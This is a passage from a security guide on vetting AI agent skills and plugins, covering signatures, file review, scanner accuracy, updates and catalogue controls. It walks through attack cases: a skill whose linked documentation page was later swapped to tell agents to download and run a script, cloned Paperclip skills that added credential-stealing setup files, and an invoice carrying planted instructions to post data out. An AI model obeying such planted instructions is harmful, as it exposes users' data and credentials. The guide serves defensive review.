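Suppose a dishonest employee at Acme adds the line that sends invoices away, and Acme signs the release as usual. The files match, the signer is correct and the provenance is accurate. Li and colleagues note more generally that a signature on SKILL.md establishes authorship but not what the instructions will do. They add that it doesn't cover packages or documents that the skill fetches later.

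None of the signature checks can catch this. Reading the files might, and limiting invoice-parser's access to the network could reduce the damage. Investigators can still use the signature afterwards to show which release contained the line and that Acme's key or account approved it.

### Who signs skills now

As of October 2026, the Agent Skills specification had no field for a signature, a digest or a verified publisher. OWASP suggests putting signature details in the free-form metadata until the format has a proper field. Clients would need a common way to read these details, and today most would ignore them.

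On ClawHub, plugins have better protection than skills. As of late November 2026, OpenClaw's *Publishing* documents trusted publishing for plugin packages, but its ready-made workflow for skills uses a stored token. Plugin authors still need a token or a manual login for the first release, and a token for any workflow that publishes when someone pushes a tag. The guide doesn't describe publisher signatures for either type. The weaker protection for skills is hard to justify on security grounds, since a skill can contain scripts and its text can direct the agent to run commands.

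GitHub's `gh skill publish` checks whether a repository has tag protection and leaked-password scanning turned on, but doesn't require either. The install command writes a skill's source details into SKILL.md. GitHub calls these details "portable provenance", but they aren't a provenance attestation because nobody signs them. GitHub also warns that it doesn't verify the skills.

Signed skills exist, but mostly in controlled collections. NVIDIA signs the skills in its own catalogue. JFrog's registry is for skills a company shares internally, and signing there is optional and requires the Enterprise+ subscription. JFrog still calls its skill repositories an open beta. The documented source fields in Claude Code's and Codex's catalogues don't include an expected signer, so a company that wants to check the signer has to do it separately.

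### Proposals for registries and capability lists

Li and colleagues propose that registries require signatures from verified publishers and give each namespace to a verified identity. They think this can be done without changing the skill format. They also want a user's approval to apply only to one content hash, so that a changed skill would need approval again. To avoid a prompt for every small correction, a client could prompt the user only when the changes pass a threshold. Choosing that threshold would be difficult, because one added sentence can make a skill harmful.

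A capability manifest is a list of what a skill may do, such as reading one folder or contacting one website. Li and colleagues argue that clients should enforce such lists. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) proposes attaching evidence that a skill stays within its list. If *D* is the set of declared capabilities and *T* is the set that appears in a session's record, the skill passes when *T* ⊆ *D* for every possible session.

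Metere combines three methods to check a skill against its list of declared capabilities. One program analyses the scripts for actions outside the list. The client blocks any tool call that the list doesn't allow. Another program searches for sequences of calls, up to a fixed length, that would break the rules. With ten declared capabilities, one category for everything else and eight calls, there are 11⁸ possible sequences, or about 214 million. The publisher signs the results, and the client repeats the checks when it loads the skill, so it doesn't have to trust the publisher's results.

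In Metere's worked example, a skill declares that it fetches pages from one website and reads a cache folder. The analysis finds that the skill's script also writes to the cache, which the author hadn't declared. Catching such errors is useful, but the guarantee depends on the analysis finding every action. Metere's software looks for text patterns by default, and could miss a script that assembles a command from fragments. A skill can also do harm without exceeding its declared permissions. If invoice-parser may read invoices and contact Acme's server, it can send every invoice there.

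*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) presents SkillFortify, a tool that compares what a skill can do with what it declares. In a test on 270 malicious and 270 harmless skills, it raised no false alarms and had an F1 score of 96.15% (F1 combines false alarms and missed cases). Those figures imply that it missed about 20 of the malicious skills.

SkillFortify's lock file has fields for signed attestations, but Bhardwaj leaves signing to a later version. The design counts a signature towards a skill's trust score, and more positive evidence can never lower that score. An attacker could therefore sign a malicious skill to make it look more trustworthy. Reporting the signer separately from any judgement about the content would be safer.

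### Is signing worth the trouble for small authors?

Someone who writes a free skill in an evening may reasonably object to compulsory signing. They would have to learn a new tool, either protect a key or tie their work to a login, and help users whose checks fail. Attackers can do the same work, and Metere notes that a malicious skill can have supply-chain attestations as good as a harmless one's. A registry that rejected unsigned skills could therefore lose honest hobbyists without keeping out determined attackers. Users may also mistake "signed" for "safe".

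Supporters of signing can reply that much of this burden comes from long-lived keys. Red Hat observes that most teams that would have to manage such keys don't sign at all, and that Sigstore adds only one step to an existing build process. This helps less when an author has no build process, but a registry could do most of the signing work, as npm does when it creates attestations for packages that use trusted publishing.

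A signature lets people recognise the same publisher across releases and download sites, but it doesn't show that a skill is safe. It adds fairly little for a single skill that a company has reviewed and pinned. It helps more when a new version appears, or when thousands of people install from a registry without reading the files.

Registries could reasonably make signing automatic where possible and optional elsewhere. They could show the signer's identity instead of a general "verified" badge, and warn users when a publisher who normally signs its releases publishes an unsigned version.

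## Reviewing the files and finding what the fingerprint leaves out

A commit pin, a fingerprint and a signature all apply to the files in invoice-parser's folder. Those files can direct the agent to outside sources, such as a web page with setup instructions, a package registry or a tool server. Whoever controls one of those sources can change what the agent does next, and every check on the folder will still pass.

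### The brand-landingpage demonstration

On June 22, 2026, AIR, the firm that later published Plugin4Shell, described testing this with a skill of its own. The skill, brand-landingpage, prompted users for details about their brand, then generated a web page for their product with Stitch, a Google design tool. According to Hoppe, AIR said the preparation took less than an hour.

A public copy of the *brand-landingpage* skill begins with a setup phase. The agent should read the documentation for Stitch's software kit and treat it as "the ground truth", install the kit if it is missing without bothering the user, check for an access key and make a test call. Hoppe points out that an honest author would write much the same for a new tool. The documentation links are at the end of the file, far from these steps, and lead to stitch-design.ai, a domain AIR owned. Google's own site for Stitch is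 stitch.withgoogle.com.

The Hacker News gives the fullest account of what AIR did with the skill:

1. AIR made the link lead to Google's genuine documentation, so anyone who followed it saw nothing wrong.
2. It proposed the skill to a GitHub collection of 156 skills with about 36,000 stars. The maintainers accepted it after a few days, and catalogues then showed the collection's stars beside AIR's skill.
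3. It ran an Instagram advertisement aimed at marketers, salespeople and designers.
4. Once enough people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page behind the link. The new page told the agent to download and run a script.
5. The script sent the user's email address to AIR and did nothing else. AIR says it counted roughly 26,000 agents this way, some of them on corporate accounts.

SKILL.md did not change in the fourth step, so its fingerprint did not change either. The Hacker News advises readers to pin versions, which is sensible in general, but a pinned copy of brand-landingpage would have contained the same link.

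A reviewer can look up Stitch's address from Google's website, so Hoppe is too pessimistic in writing that anyone who doesn't know it by heart "has no chance of noticing" the false one. Google's developers also publish their own skill for the kit, *stitch-sdk-usage*, from the GitHub repository google-labs-code/stitch-sdk. But correcting the address would have solved only part of the problem, because Google can change its documentation too.

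### What outsiders could confirm

In *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million*, Townsend (2026) describes AIR's product as a firewall that evaluates skills, plugins and tool servers, so it matters which parts of the story come only from the firm.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The skill contained these instructions and links | The file was still in the collection when Hoppe wrote about it on September 23 |
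| The collection's maintainers reviewed and accepted it | The pull request and review are public on GitHub |
| Scanners passed it | Dated public scan records |
| AIR swapped the page, and the script took only email addresses | AIR's account |
| The script reached 26,000 agents, some of them corporate | AIR's account |
| AIR could have taken full control of every agent | AIR's account |

The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* also treats the last two claims as unconfirmed. The public install counts are 39,900 on skills.sh's *brand-landingpage* (2026), 30,624 on Vibe Index's *brand-landingpage* (2026) and about 20,200 on Claude Code Marketplaces' *Brand Landingpage* (2026). These counts are undated and may come from the same source at different times. They make a five-figure total plausible, but they don't show that agents later opened the link and ran the script.

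The scan records are more informative. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *brand-landingpage* (2026), from one of the scanners on skills.sh, rated the skill "SAFE" on April 23 and described stitch-design.ai as "the vendor's domain". The scanner's second *brand-landingpage* record, from May 2, covers the copy in the popular collection. It gives the same rating and mentions the installation but not the linked site. Skillstore's *brand-landingpage* (2026) reproduces a May 23 audit by Claude, which reviewed 295 automated findings and concluded that the addresses were "legitimate documentation links".

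Two of the audits noticed the address and accepted it as Stitch's, a mistake about publisher identity that a scanner could have made with any look-alike domain. Press reports attributed these passes to scanners examining only the submitted package, which explains why they missed the later page swap but not why two of them misidentified the publisher.

### Finding everything outside the fingerprint

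An address can also become dangerous even if the skill's author never planned it, as happened with the placeholder domains that Ahmed reported. The Hacker News' *Placeholder third-party[.]com Referenced Across 1,700+ Repositories Now Serves Malicious Content* (2026) describes another placeholder domain, which by September was showing Windows users a page that tried to trick them into running a harmful command.

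Packages add to the problem because one skill can call on npm, pip, Homebrew, apt and several other package managers, so a single installation may bring in software from sources the user never considered (*skills registry threat models*, 2026). Malware is also most often disguised as a prerequisite. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) collected 703 malicious skills from public sources, and 607 of them asked the user or agent to install a fake one. Two accounts had published 81% of the skills, so the figure mostly reflects a few campaigns, but a reviewer should still read any "Prerequisites" section first.

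The tools team can start with two searches in its clone of the reviewed commit:

```
git grep -nE 'https?://'
git grep -nE '(pip|npm|brew|cargo|go) install|apt(-get)? install|npx |uvx |curl |wget '
```

The first lists web addresses and the second lists common commands for installing or downloading things. In brand-landingpage's SKILL.md, the first search finds the two links and the second finds nothing, because the text describes the installation in ordinary English. Someone therefore has to read the instructions too, and write down every case of the following:

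- **Links the agent should follow.** Words such as "consult", "see the latest guide" or "follow the documentation" matter more than the link itself.
- **Packages without a fixed version.** These include packages that other packages bring in.
- **Programs that a script downloads.** A script can build an address from several pieces, so the search may miss it.
- **Tool servers.** In a Claude Code plugin, they are usually in `.mcp.json` or the manifest. Some run on the user's machine and others belong to an outside company.
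- **Other skills.** An instruction to run `npx skills add` brings in a new publisher with its own files and links.
- **Changes outside the skill's folder.** Guo and colleagues found a skill called project-init whose setup script added a hook to Claude Code's settings. Every later session then fetched and ran the attacker's code, even if the user never used the skill again. Deleting the skill's folder wouldn't have removed the hook.

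A trial run on an isolated machine, with a record of every network connection, can reveal addresses the reader missed. It shows only what happened during that run, so it can't prove the list is complete.

### Copying, pinning, blocking or accepting

The team then has to decide what to do about each item:

| Outside content | Usually the best choice | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A page the agent follows | Copy the text into the skill after reading it | The copy goes out of date |
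| A package | Pin the exact version and its digest | Perhaps nobody has read the package |
| A downloaded program | Include the reviewed file, or make the script check its digest | A compiled program is hard to review |
| A tool server that runs locally | Pin its package | It may contact a remote service |
| A remote tool server | Block it, or accept a known provider with limited access | The provider can change it at any time |
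| Another skill | Remove the instruction and review that skill separately | The first skill may work less well |

Copying a page into the skill changes the commit hash and the fingerprint, so any signature by Acme no longer covers the result. The company using the skill would in effect become the publisher of its own version, and would have to repeat the edit for each new release. This may be worthwhile for a skill that many employees use every day. Otherwise it's easier to ask Acme to include the text in its next release.

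The team can often pin a package without editing the skill, by installing it on employees' machines beforehand. For a Python package, it would write the version and digest in a file and pass that file to pip (the digest here is invented and shortened):

```
# requirements.txt
pypdf==6.1.0 --hash=sha256:7c1e04ab...

pip install --require-hashes --only-binary :all: -r requirements.txt
```

With `--require-hashes`, pip refuses any package whose digest isn't in the file, including pypdf's dependencies. The second option stops pip from building a package from source, a step that can run the package's own code.

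Blocking an address also doesn't change the skill's files, but the agent may have several ways to reach that address, such as a built-in tool for fetching pages or a shell command. A block on one may not affect the others, so the team has to test each one.

Some risks are reasonable to accept. A licence link that no instruction mentions is unlikely to matter, and a company that already trusts a provider with its invoices may also trust that provider's tool server. The record should name the person who accepted the risk and give the reason, so that readers can distinguish an accepted risk from one that nobody reviewed.

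### Reading the files

Reviewers should read SKILL.md as raw text as well as on GitHub's formatted page. The formatted page leaves out comments in the file, but the agent reads the raw text. Some characters are invisible in both views, and this command lists every line that contains anything other than plain English letters, digits and punctuation:

```
git grep -nP '[^\x00-\x7F]'
```

Most results will be harmless, such as an accented name or a curly quotation mark, but there is no good reason for a file to contain a long run of invisible characters.

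Malicious instructions that fit a skill's apparent purpose are a greater danger than hidden text, however. When Guo and colleagues tested both on a real coding agent, the instructions that fitted the purpose worked in 89.7% of attempts and the hidden ones in 62.5%. A reviewer who looks only for concealed text may miss a plainly written instruction to upload invoices "for quality control". It is more useful to check whether the skill's stated task needs each instruction.

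Sometimes a reviewer can't answer that question from a single file. *MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill advertised as helping with remote-access problems. Its SKILL.md told the agent to prepare a bundle of diagnostic files, a settings file added the user's Amazon cloud credentials to that bundle, and a script sent the bundle to an outside server. Each file looked fairly ordinary on its own. The reviewer can catch this by tracing a sensitive item, such as a password file, through all of the skill's files to see where it ends up.

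The reviewer also has to list what the plugin may do without asking. The list should cover the `allowed-tools` field, every hook, every tool server and any access keys the skill expects to find. It should also include compiled programs and other files that nobody can read, marked as unread.

Finally, the review has to identify the files it covers. Socket's *landing-page* (2026), a scan record for a different skill, includes the full commit hash in the skill's address. It also lists a remotely installed program and other skills that the skill installs. Gen Agent Trust Hub's two records for brand-landingpage give the date and time of the scan but no commit, so a reader who sees "SAFE" can't tell which version it applies to.

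A company can review a skill's files once for all its employees. AI Engineer (2026) summarises a talk by Lucas Palma, a security manager at the digital bank Nubank, whose system reviews skills before developers receive them. A central reviewer gets better with practice and can keep one list of accepted risks. Employees who each skim the README probably won't do either.

### How much a scanner's verdict is worth

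Scanners can read thousands of skills in the time a person needs for one, but their results differ widely. Holzbauer and colleagues found that Socket's scanner failed 3.79% of the skills it examined on Skills.sh, while OpenClaw's scanner failed 41.93% on ClawHub. The two scanners examined different skills, so part of the gap may reflect real differences between the skills. The researchers also compared five scanners on the same 27,111 skills from Skills.sh. Of the 8,402 skills that at least one scanner flagged, 6,032 were flagged by only one and 33 by all five.

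This comparison measures agreement, not accuracy, because nobody knew which skills were malicious. Holzbauer and colleagues then examined 2,887 flagged skills alongside the rest of the repositories that contained them and found only 15 still suspicious, which suggests that most flags were false alarms. But their method counts a repository's popularity and age in its favor, and AIR's skill was in someone else's popular collection.

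Guo and colleagues could measure accuracy, since they knew the right answers. They tested twelve scanner configurations on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. Seven of the results show the range:

| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, with a language model | 98.4% | 937 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, with a language model | 92.7% | 1,465 |
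| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 620 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, rules only | 35.6% | 384 |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 82 |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 4 |
| Skill Security Scan | 8.7% | 858 |

Half of the skills in this test were malicious, but the share in a real marketplace is far lower. *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii et al., 2026) examined 3,984 skills and confirmed 76 as malicious, or 1.9%. At that rate, 1,000 skills would include 19 malicious ones. Sentry's scanner would catch nearly all 19, but it would also flag about 230 of the 981 harmless skills, so only about one in thirteen flagged skills would be malicious.

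Flags are easy to confuse with confirmed attacks. Wang and colleagues write that the same Snyk study documented 1,467 malicious payloads, but in Snyk's table that is the number of skills with any security issue.

A pass from Sentry's scanner looks more useful, since it missed only 64 malicious skills. But a language model wrote most of the malicious skills in the test, and real attackers may write different ones. The researchers also kept a generated skill only if it did something harmful when they ran it. A skill like brand-landingpage, whose linked page became harmful only later, couldn't have met that condition, so the 98.4% doesn't cover such skills.

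Scanners' results also depend on the kind of attack. AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2% of the skills with malicious code but 74.8% of those with malicious instructions. VirusTotal's score was 66 percentage points higher on the 703 skills from public sources than on the full set, because most of the public skills came from a few campaigns that delivered recognisable malware. A vendor's advertised detection rate therefore means little unless the vendor says which skills it tested the scanner on.

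Attackers can also get around scanners. The Hacker News reports that three weeks before AIR's announcement, Trail of Bits got past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners on skills.sh.

The wording of a finding is often more useful than the rating. Snyk's *landing-page-design* (2026) warns of a "runtime URL that controls agent", which gives the reviewer an item for the list. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *landing-page-design* (2026) rates that skill "HIGH" risk because its files openly download and run a program. The same scanner passed brand-landingpage, which left the download to the agent. For invoice-parser, the tools team could run two scanners of different kinds, investigate every finding, and not count a clean result as evidence that the skill is safe.

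### Skills that are safe only separately

Suppose the company has also approved a skill called team-updates, which posts messages to an outside chat service and never reads anything confidential. The invoice-parser skill reads confidential invoices but doesn't need to send them anywhere. If an employee uses both skills in one session, the agent can read confidential invoices and post messages to the outside service.

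The danger comes from the invoices, because outsiders write them. A dishonest supplier could write in a PDF invoice that the reader should post the month's totals to a certain chat channel. If the agent mistakes this for an instruction, it can use team-updates to comply. Security researchers call this combination a toxic flow.

| | Reads private data | Reads text from outsiders | Can send data out |
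|---|---|---|---|
| invoice-parser | Yes | Yes | No |
| team-updates | No | No | Yes |
| Both in one session | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Forty approved skills make 780 possible pairs, too many to review one at a time. The team can instead fill in one row per skill and look for sessions that would have "Yes" in all three columns. It can then keep team-updates off the finance department's machines, or require a person to approve every message the skill sends.

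The "No" for invoice-parser is correct only if the company restricts the agent's network access, since the agent could otherwise send data out from its own shell.

### The completed review of invoice-parser

J. Okafor, the reviewer on the tools team, reads all four files at the pinned commit and finds three things that the fingerprint doesn't cover. Under the instructions in SKILL.md, the agent installs pypdf, a library for reading PDFs, if it is missing, and consults a layout guide on acme.example for invoices from unfamiliar suppliers. extract.py downloads the latest version of a currency converter from Acme whenever an invoice isn't in euros.

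| Content | Covered by the fingerprint? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| `plugin.json` | Yes | Approved; no hooks or tool servers |
| `SKILL.md` | Yes | Approved; read as raw text and as a formatted page |
| `scripts/extract.py` | Yes | Approved, apart from the download |
| `references/vendors.md` | Yes | Approved |
| The pypdf package | No | Pin: the company installs version 6.1.0 beforehand |
| The layout guide | No | Block: employees enter these invoices by hand |
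| The currency converter | No | Block: the team asks Acme to include it in a later release |
| The text of each invoice | No | Accept: the agent has no way to send data out |

The identity check established that acme.example belongs to Acme. The team still blocks the guide, because otherwise an intruder on Acme's website could give instructions to an agent that reads the company's invoices. Blocking the converter inconveniences the finance department, which receives a few invoices in dollars each month, but Okafor considers that acceptable because nobody has seen the program.

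None of these decisions changes a file, so the commit and fingerprint stay the same. The team adds the results to its existing record (the fingerprint is invented and shortened):

```
Fingerprint:   sha256:9b41d7e0... (SHA-256 of the sorted list of file digests)
Files read:    4 of 4, raw text; SKILL.md also as a formatted page
Unread files:  none
Permissions:   allowed-tools lists Python only; no hooks, no tool servers
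Pinned:        pypdf 6.1.0, by digest; package itself not reviewed
Blocked:       acme.example and files.acme.example, for the agent only
Accepted:      text from suppliers' invoices (J. Okafor)
Condition:     not in the same session as team-updates
Scanners:      two run; one flag, for the converter download
```

Before the employee gets access, the team tests the plugin on an invoice in dollars and on one from an unfamiliar supplier. The script and the agent's own tool for fetching pages should both fail when they try to reach Acme's servers.

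## Updating, withdrawing and managing approved skills

Suppose Acme releases version 2.1.0 of invoice-parser two months after the review. The company's catalogue still lists the commit for version 2.0.0, so employees' machines stay on that version until the tools team updates the entry.

### Fixed versions and security fixes

Automatic updates deliver malicious releases as quickly as security fixes, and pinning a version holds back both. The team can't tell whether a new release is malicious or a fix until somebody reads the changes.

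According to Anthropic, Claude Code automatically updates plugins from Anthropic's own marketplaces, but updates those from other marketplaces automatically only if someone turns that on. Trent is therefore only partly right to describe automatic updating as the default. When the setting is on, the client checks for updates within about ten minutes of a session starting, and the new files load at the next launch or when the user reloads plugins.

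A company can deliver updates quickly and still keep its pins. Administrators turn on automatic updating for the company's own catalogue, and every entry keeps its full commit hash. A new release from Acme then has no effect until the team approves it and changes the hash. Employees' clients then fetch the new version automatically, provided that the version number has changed too.

Some plugins need two update rules. Atlan, a data-catalogue company, documents a plugin for tracing Claude Code sessions that consists of a small wrapper and a separate program. Pinning the wrapper to a tag doesn't pin the program, so employees can receive new code while the plugin's commit stays the same.

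A security fix should be approved faster than an ordinary release, but an attacker can also write "urgent security fix" in the release notes. The team can shorten the waiting period for such a release and still read the changes. If the vulnerability is serious and nobody can read the changes that day, switching the plugin off for a day is usually the safest choice.

### The Paperclip skills

In August 2026 Zenity Labs, the research group of a company that sells security software for AI agents, reported a family of cloned skills that turned malicious after people had begun installing them. Its report, *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, traces the skills to a GitHub account called karli-paperclip. The attacker copied the repository of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, from the real organisation, paperclipai, to a new one, getpaperclipai.

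| Date | What changed | What would have revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| July 2 | The attacker copied the whole repository | Comparing the account name with the real one |
| July 5 | Installs appeared on skills.sh; the skills matched the originals | The same comparison; reading the skills would have found nothing |
| July 6 | Malicious code entered Paperclip's server program, outside the skills' folders | Comparing the whole repository with the previous version |
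| July 11 | A new file, `setup-installation.md`, appeared in seven places | Comparing the skills' folders |
| July 30 | Installing Paperclip from the clone now ran malicious code automatically | Comparing the whole repository |

The July 11 update was the first that would have shown up in a comparison of the skills' own files. The new setup file contained instructions to download a program without checking certificates, run it and delete it. The program collected login keys, cloud credentials and other secrets. A reviewer who reread only the main SKILL.md files could have missed the command, because those files described ordinary tasks and sent the agent to the setup file only when Paperclip wasn't running. Some skills led to the command through another skill in the family.

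Checking for a change of publisher would have found nothing, because the same attacker controlled the account throughout. Pinning to the July 5 commit would have kept the setup file out.

By August 2, skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installs across the family. Zenity Labs warns that this total adds up the counters of several skills that shared a repository and referred to one another, so it isn't a count of users. It also includes installs from before July 11, when the skills were still clean. Nobody has published the number of victims.

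### How long to wait

The same attacker also put two malicious packages on PyPI. Outside researchers and an automated scanner found the first in under two hours, and a researcher found the second within an hour. A company that waited a day before installing new packages would have avoided both.

The skills went undetected for much longer. Zenity Labs noticed them on August 1, three weeks after they turned malicious, so two weeks would have been too short a wait, though thirty days would have worked. Even thirty days isn't always enough. Zenity (2026) describes another malicious skill that went undetected for several months and was installed more than 250,000 times.

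Waiting to install an update helps only if someone examines the new version in the meantime. On PyPI, researchers and automated systems examine packages soon after publication, so problems can be found even if every user waits. Skill registries seem to get less of this attention. Waiting causes little inconvenience when the installed tool already works, but it can't replace reading the changes.

A reasonable default is to wait thirty days before adopting an ordinary update, and a day or two for a security fix that the team has read. The team should count from the day it first recorded the new commit, since the commit's author chooses the date inside it. If the tag moves to a different commit, the count starts again.

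During the wait, a few volunteers can try the new version on machines without confidential data. Anthropic suggests separate "stable" and "latest" catalogues for this. The trial is good at finding bugs, but the volunteers probably wouldn't notice a skill secretly copying their passwords.

### From version 2.0.0 to 2.1.0

The tools team makes a fresh clone of Acme's repository and runs:

```
OLD=3f9c1e7ab2d4805c6e91f0b7d8a4c25e6b7f1093
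NEW=$(git rev-parse 'v2.1.0^{commit}')

gh api repos/acme-labs/invoice-parser --jq '.id, .owner.id'
git merge-base --is-ancestor $OLD $NEW && echo "continues old history"
git diff --name-status $OLD $NEW
git diff $OLD $NEW
```

1. **Confirm that the publisher is unchanged.** The repository's and owner's numbers should match the team's record, and so should the signer if Acme signs its releases. If any of them differs, the team repeats the identity check before going on.
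2. **Confirm that the new version continues the old one.** If it does, the `git merge-base` command prints "continues old history". If the command prints nothing, Acme may have rebuilt its repository, and the team should ask why.
3. **List the changed files.** The list should cover the whole repository, because hooks sit outside the skill's folder and the first malicious change to Paperclip did too.
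4. **Read every changed line,** along with enough of the surrounding text to understand it. Changes to the skill's description matter even if few people use the skill, because every session loads it.
5. **Look for new permissions, secrets and links.** Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise* recommends listing all commands, file operations and tools, confirming where outside links lead, and looking for ways to send data out, including through Claude's own replies. For an update, the team can concentrate on what is new.
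6. **Wait for the set period.**
7. **Record the new commit and fingerprint,** and have a second person compare them with the catalogue entry.
8. **Keep the old version.** The team should store the files themselves, since Acme could delete the old commit.

For version 2.1.0, the list of changed files is short (M means modified and A means added):

```
M  .claude-plugin/plugin.json
M  skills/invoice-parser/SKILL.md
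A  skills/invoice-parser/scripts/convert.py
M  skills/invoice-parser/scripts/extract.py
```

As the team asked, Acme now includes the currency converter in the skill as a readable script, and `extract.py` no longer downloads it. But `convert.py` fetches exchange rates from a new address, `rates.acme.example`, and `SKILL.md` contains an instruction for the agent to take an access key from the user's environment.

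If the team allowed the connection, the agent would have a way to send invoice data out, which would undo a condition of the first approval. Okafor therefore approves the release with the address blocked. The script also accepts a rate that the user types in, so the finance department can now process its dollar invoices. The record of the update reads (new hashes invented):

```
Plugin:       invoice-parser, v2.0.0 to v2.1.0
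Publisher:    repository 700412233 and owner 81520947, both unchanged
Old commit:   3f9c1e7ab2d4805c6e91f0b7d8a4c25e6b7f1093 (copy kept)
New commit:   a47d02c95be8136f70d4e1b29c5f8a6037be91d4
Fingerprint:  sha256:c50e83fa...
New access:   rates.acme.example (blocked); access key (not issued)
First seen:   3 Feb 2027
Approved:     5 Mar 2027, J. Okafor
```

If 2.1.0 turns out to be faulty, the team puts the old hash back in the catalogue. The two releases have different version numbers, so Claude Code should treat the old one as an update. A rollback restores the skill's files but doesn't undo anything the faulty version did elsewhere, such as adding a hook to the user's settings.

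### Approving a version

Claude's business plans offer a partial equivalent of Li and colleagues' proposal to tie approval to a content hash. Anthropic's *Provision and manage skills for your organization* describes a review setting that shows an owner one fixed version of a submitted skill, with all its files and the changes since the last approved version. The author can keep editing, but colleagues stay on the approved version until an owner approves another.

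When employees share a skill directly with each other, however, recipients automatically get the author's latest version the next time they use it, according to Anthropic's *Use skills in Claude*. A recipient who has reviewed the skill can therefore later run instructions they haven't read.

The main drawback of approving each version is the number of prompts. If 100 employees have the same 40 skills, and each skill changes twice a month, prompting every user about every change would produce 8,000 prompts a month. At 80 prompts each, most people would soon approve updates without reading them. If the tools team decides for everyone, it makes 80 decisions a month.

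The team can safely skip some of those. A repository that holds many skills gets a new commit whenever any of them changes, but the tree hash of an unchanged plugin stays the same, so its existing approval still applies. The exception is a skill whose instructions have the agent install software from elsewhere in the repository, as the Paperclip skills did.

### What the comparisons cost

Suppose a company approves 40 skills, each is updated twice a month, and comparing two versions takes ten minutes. The company would make 80 comparisons a month, which would take about 13 hours.

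The team can save time by reviewing updates in batches. Nobody at the company installs the versions in between, so the team only needs to compare the approved version with the latest eligible one. Comparisons with more changes take longer, so the table assumes 12 minutes for a month's changes and 20 for a quarter's.

| Arrangement | Comparisons | Time per month |
|---|---|---|
| 40 skills, every update | 80 a month | 13 hours 20 minutes |
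| 40 skills, once a month | 40 a month | 8 hours |
| 40 skills, once a quarter | 40 a quarter | About 4 hours 30 minutes |
| 15 skills, every update | 30 a month | 5 hours |
| 15 skills, once a month | 15 a month | 3 hours |

Batching updates delays fixes, so security releases need a separate route. Removing skills from the approved list doesn't have this drawback if nobody needs them. To help the team find candidates for removal, an inventory page in Claude's organisation settings shows how many people used each skill or plugin in the last 30 days. Claude Code has a similar list of plugins a user hasn't opened recently, but hides it when the company restricts marketplaces.

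The ten-minute figure is a guess. A corrected typo takes one minute to check, while a rewritten script could take an afternoon. A team can time its first twenty comparisons and use its own figure in the calculation.

### Who is trusted in each arrangement

| Arrangement | Whom the company trusts | What it still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| List of permitted marketplaces | The maintainers of every catalogue on the list | Check how they choose and pin plugins |
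| Private mirror | Its own reviewers, and anyone who can change the mirror | Compare and copy every update |
| Vendor that maintains skills | The vendor's staff, rules and software | Read the vendor's changes to important skills |
| Platform scanning | The platform's scanner, and whoever may overrule it | Review what the scanner doesn't cover |

#### Permitted marketplaces

In Claude Code, administrators can limit which marketplaces people use by setting a list called `strictKnownMarketplaces`. Without the list, users can add any marketplace. An empty list blocks all of them, including Anthropic's. Claude Code checks the list at every installation and update, so employees can't install or update anything from an unlisted marketplace, even if they added it before the list existed.

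The same list gives weaker protection in Anthropic's other products. Anthropic's *Manage plugins for your organization* explains that Claude and Claude Cowork check the list only when someone adds a marketplace from a git repository. Marketplaces added earlier stay, and the list doesn't apply to plugin files that users upload. Administrators also have to set the list in the organisation's settings, because a settings file on an employee's computer affects only Claude Code.

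GitHub has a comparable system for Copilot. According to GitHub's *About enterprise-managed plugin standards*, administrators can also require or block individual plugins, and they keep the rules in a git repository where a second person can review each change. The rules apply only to supported versions of the client.

#### A private mirror

With a mirror, the team copies the reviewed files into the company's own repository and lists them there. Neither Acme nor a stranger who takes over Acme's address can change that copy. Mirroring also avoids flaws in how clients honour pins to other people's repositories. The Next Web likewise advises companies to bring in skills through a single source they control. However, the company doesn't get fixes until somebody copies them into the mirror.

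Companies on Claude's Team and Enterprise plans can distribute a mirror through their organisation settings. If the mirror is on github.com, its repository has to be private or internal. If a synchronisation fails, members keep the last version they received, which helps during an outage but also means they keep a plugin the team is trying to remove. Anthropic's instructions are inconsistent about whether a direct push starts a synchronisation, so after an urgent change somebody should start one by hand and check the result.

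#### A vendor that maintains skills

Chainguard, known for security-hardened software packages, offers a catalogue of skills that it has modified. An automated agent takes skills from skills.sh, tightens settings such as shell access and tool permissions, and saves each fix as a separate change. It repeats this work when the original skill or Chainguard's rules change. Customers can read the full difference between the original and modified versions, which makes the skills easier to audit than if they were only marked "approved".

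Chainguard announced the service in beta. At the time, it was still planning to add detection of outside dependencies and encoded programs, both of which the Paperclip skills used. Developers install a skill by copying its SKILL.md file, so someone has to notice when Chainguard releases a newer version. For a company without reviewers, the service could still be a clear improvement over installing directly from skills.sh.

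#### Platform scanning

Anthropic scans third-party skills and plugins when someone uploads or edits them, but only on Enterprise plans. Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning* says the scan is on by default for Enterprise organisations that hadn't chosen a setting before October 2, 2026. The scan blocks a skill that fails, but users can still use one with a warning if they accept the risk. Where Anthropic has made the option available, an owner can overrule a result for that version only.

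The scan doesn't cover skills added before the company turned it on, skills users create with Claude, or tool servers. It isn't available to organisations that manage their own encryption keys or use Anthropic's zero-retention or HIPAA settings (HIPAA is the US law on health data).

| Claude plan | Scan of uploaded skills | Default rule for publishing to the whole organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Free, Pro, Max and Ultra | No | Not applicable |
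| Team | No | Open, without review |
| Enterprise with scanning on | Yes | Open, once the scan passes |
| Enterprise with scanning off | No | An owner's review |

These defaults don't replace an organisation's earlier choices. On a Team plan with the default rule, any member can publish a skill to all their colleagues without a scan or a review.

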